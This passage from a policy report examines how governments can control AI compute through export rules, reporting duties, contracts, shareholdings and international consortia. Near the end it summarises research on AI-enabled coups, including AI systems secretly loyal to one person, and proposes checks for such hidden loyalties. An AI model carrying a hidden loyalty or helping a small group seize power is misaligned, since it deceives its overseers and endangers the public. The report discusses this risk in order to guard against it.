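Enforcement also depends largely on control over hardware exports. A data centre that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence after the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a neocloud that needs new chips every year. An operator that doesn't plan to buy more American chips has less to lose, though BIS could still pursue it for transfers that required a licence.

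The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis by letting it regulate remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that industry groups and foreign governments were resisting such a broad power over an international service. By contrast, IAPS, a policy institute, argues in its briefing *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

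#### The expected effect on Chinese developers

The rule has already disrupted business in South-East Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the region's four affected countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

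SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and keep running finished models abroad. This makes sense because inference is easier than training to spread over small sites. But BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so some Chinese developers may still be able to train abroad.

Chinese developers have other sources too. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for selling certain chips to China itself. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the supplier sells for use in the United States, and the recipient must check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Smuggling is another source. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 865 H100-equivalents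 per megawatt, the rate Epoch used for Anthropic, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice Epoch's central estimate for the end of 2025.

The rule will probably slow Chinese developers without stopping them. It will probably also strengthen the hyperscalers, because a Malaysian neocloud now needs a licence for every shipment of advanced chips, while Microsoft or Google can import the same chips by filing reports.

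### Earlier American attempts

BIS proposed a much broader system of customer checks in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The proposal came close to what Heim and colleagues wanted, but it covered only foreign customers. The Biden administration left office without finishing it.

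California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer that rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to promptly shut down the machines that customer was using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

#### Limits on where owners could put their chips

In January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It allowed fairly free trade with 18 allies and small shipments to most other countries. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, trusted cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world.

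In return, these companies had to accept limits on where they located their AI computing power worldwide. An American company had to keep at least half of it in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the 18 allied countries combined. It could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group.

The effect of these limits would have depended on the size of an owner's fleet. Under the 7 per cent limit, Google, with 5 million H100-equivalents, could have placed 350,000 in the United Arab Emirates, while Oracle, with about 1 million, could have placed only 70,000. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would hold about 1 million if it used the same chips as the first phase. To own all of them, a company would have needed a worldwide fleet of 15 million, three times the size of Google's.

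The AI Diffusion Rule would have kept most frontier compute within reach of American law, but it would also have limited how much AI capacity friendly countries could host. After protests from industry and other governments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in a November 2026 rule. American policy now focuses mainly on who uses the chips and who might divert them.

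### European and Chinese duties

The EU puts most of its AI duties on developers. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations in training or the developer learns that it will. The cloud company that supplies the chips has no matching duty to report the run.

EU law regulates data centres for other purposes. Larger cloud and data centre companies must protect their systems and report serious security incidents, and data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use every year. Regulators could use the energy data to find large sites, but not to learn who is training which models.

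China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months and, for many services, to verify their users' real identities. The state can therefore find out who rents compute, although the law doesn't target large training runs. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had also told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

### Land, contracts, emergency orders and shares

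A government can also attach conditions to something an owner needs. At Ports-Pike in Ohio, the US government could use the land lease or the power contract to require security checks or inspections. A government has the most leverage before the owner has signed all the agreements, because changing the terms later could expose it to claims for compensation.

A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that use 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, and a government would need a different legal basis to stop a training run this way, but the requirement shows that a physical off switch is feasible.

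Defence contracts give the government influence over companies that want its business. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of Anthropic's compute and all have military contracts, so the announcement, taken literally, would have cut off that supply. The formal order was narrower, and Anthropic challenged it in court. A developer that rents its chips can therefore suffer from pressure on its suppliers even if it gives up its own government contracts.

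In an emergency, the president can compel compute owners instead of bargaining with them. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew every few years, has let presidents put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. It could be used to claim capacity that an owner has already promised to someone else. In a 2023 executive order, Biden used the law to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Owners of clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second (about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision) had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

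#### A government as shareholder

In 2026 OpenAI reportedly offered the US government a stake in the company. The government had already taken a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, without a board seat, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the public part of the profits but little control. It also wouldn't give the government ownership of much compute, because OpenAI rents most of its chips.

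A government could require a compute owner to give it a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain company decisions. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a single share that has no right to profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in a compute owner could let a government block the sale of a data center campus or a contract with a foreign customer.

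The objection to a large ordinary stake is that it gives the government a financial reason to regulate the company less strictly. If the government owned 10 per cent of a developer worth $1 trillion, a safety order that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the public $20 billion on paper. Competitors would also have good reason to doubt that the government was treating them equally.

### The dispute over concentrated ownership

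Seven American companies own about 78 per cent of the world's AI compute, so one government could inspect most of it by dealing with only those companies. A coordinated slowdown would also be easier to arrange and verify than if the compute were spread among thousands of owners.

Concentrated ownership helps regulators less as the regulated clusters get smaller. The owners that Epoch groups as "everyone else" have about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 1,600 clusters as large as the one that trained DeepSeek V3. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes monitoring any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Rules that strict would apply to a great many owners, however large the biggest ones became.

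During a slowdown, developers would also have to keep making the contract payments that fund the data centres. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 whether or not it trains new models. It could use idle training chips to serve customers, but if every developer did that, prices would probably fall and the weaker neoclouds could default. A government that ordered a long pause would have to decide who bore those losses, and lenders would join the owners in lobbying against the pause.

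#### Power over the state

*Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and West, 2023), a report for the AI Now Institute, treats concentration as a problem in itself, because developers that rely on a few companies for compute are subject to those companies' terms. It suggests separating cloud infrastructure from AI development. This would also give regulators an independent operator to deal with, which they lack when Google and Meta develop AI on their own infrastructure.

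Governments can come to depend on the compute owners they regulate. If a country's army runs its software on three companies' machines, the government can't easily shut down any of those companies. Owners can also choose where to build next, which gives them influence over any state that wants the investment. So although a few large companies may be easier to inspect than many small ones, they may also be harder to punish.

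A more extreme worry is that somebody could use the compute to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that coup leaders have always needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse. They are particularly concerned about a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful systems, and about AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person. That person could as easily be a head of state as a chief executive.

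Legal ownership is a poor guide to this danger. Blue Owl owns most of Hyperion but couldn't run a model there. The greater concern is people who control a company that both develops AI and runs the chips. Musk is the clearest example. He is expected to hold about 82 per cent of SpaceX's votes after its share sale, and Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's. Other shareholders therefore couldn't stop them, though this isn't evidence that either has bad intentions. Davidson and colleagues recommend clear rules on how companies and governments may use their AI systems, checks for hidden loyalties in those systems, and access for several institutions so that no group has the best systems to itself.

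#### A multinational consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes putting frontier compute under several governments instead. A single international facility would have the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, and such work would be banned elsewhere. This would end the race between companies, and participating countries would share the benefits.

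Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) suggest a more modest model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat, a satellite organisation, in 1964. Members held shares roughly in proportion to how much they used the system and paid into it, and the American share began at 61 per cent. The United States could therefore join without giving up control at the start, while other countries gained a real stake in the system.

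Critics usually reply that a single project would create the concentration of power that people fear. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument. Several competing projects can expose each other's abuses, whereas whoever took over a monopoly would have no comparable rival. Supporters can answer that a consortium of many governments has more internal checks than a company controlled by its founder, but that depends on the voting rules, which a dominant member could ignore in a crisis.

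Another obstacle is the cost of a 10-gigawatt consortium, about $410 billion at roughly $41 billion per gigawatt. The consortium would still need the developers' engineers and models. A ban on everyone else would also require China's agreement or a way to enforce it without China.

Governments could lease capacity from existing owners instead of buying the chips, and insist on a joint veto over who uses it. The EU has done this at its gigafactories while paying for perhaps a tenth of the machine time. Leasing would be much cheaper, but the operator would still physically control the machines, so the governments would need their own staff on site to make the veto reliable.
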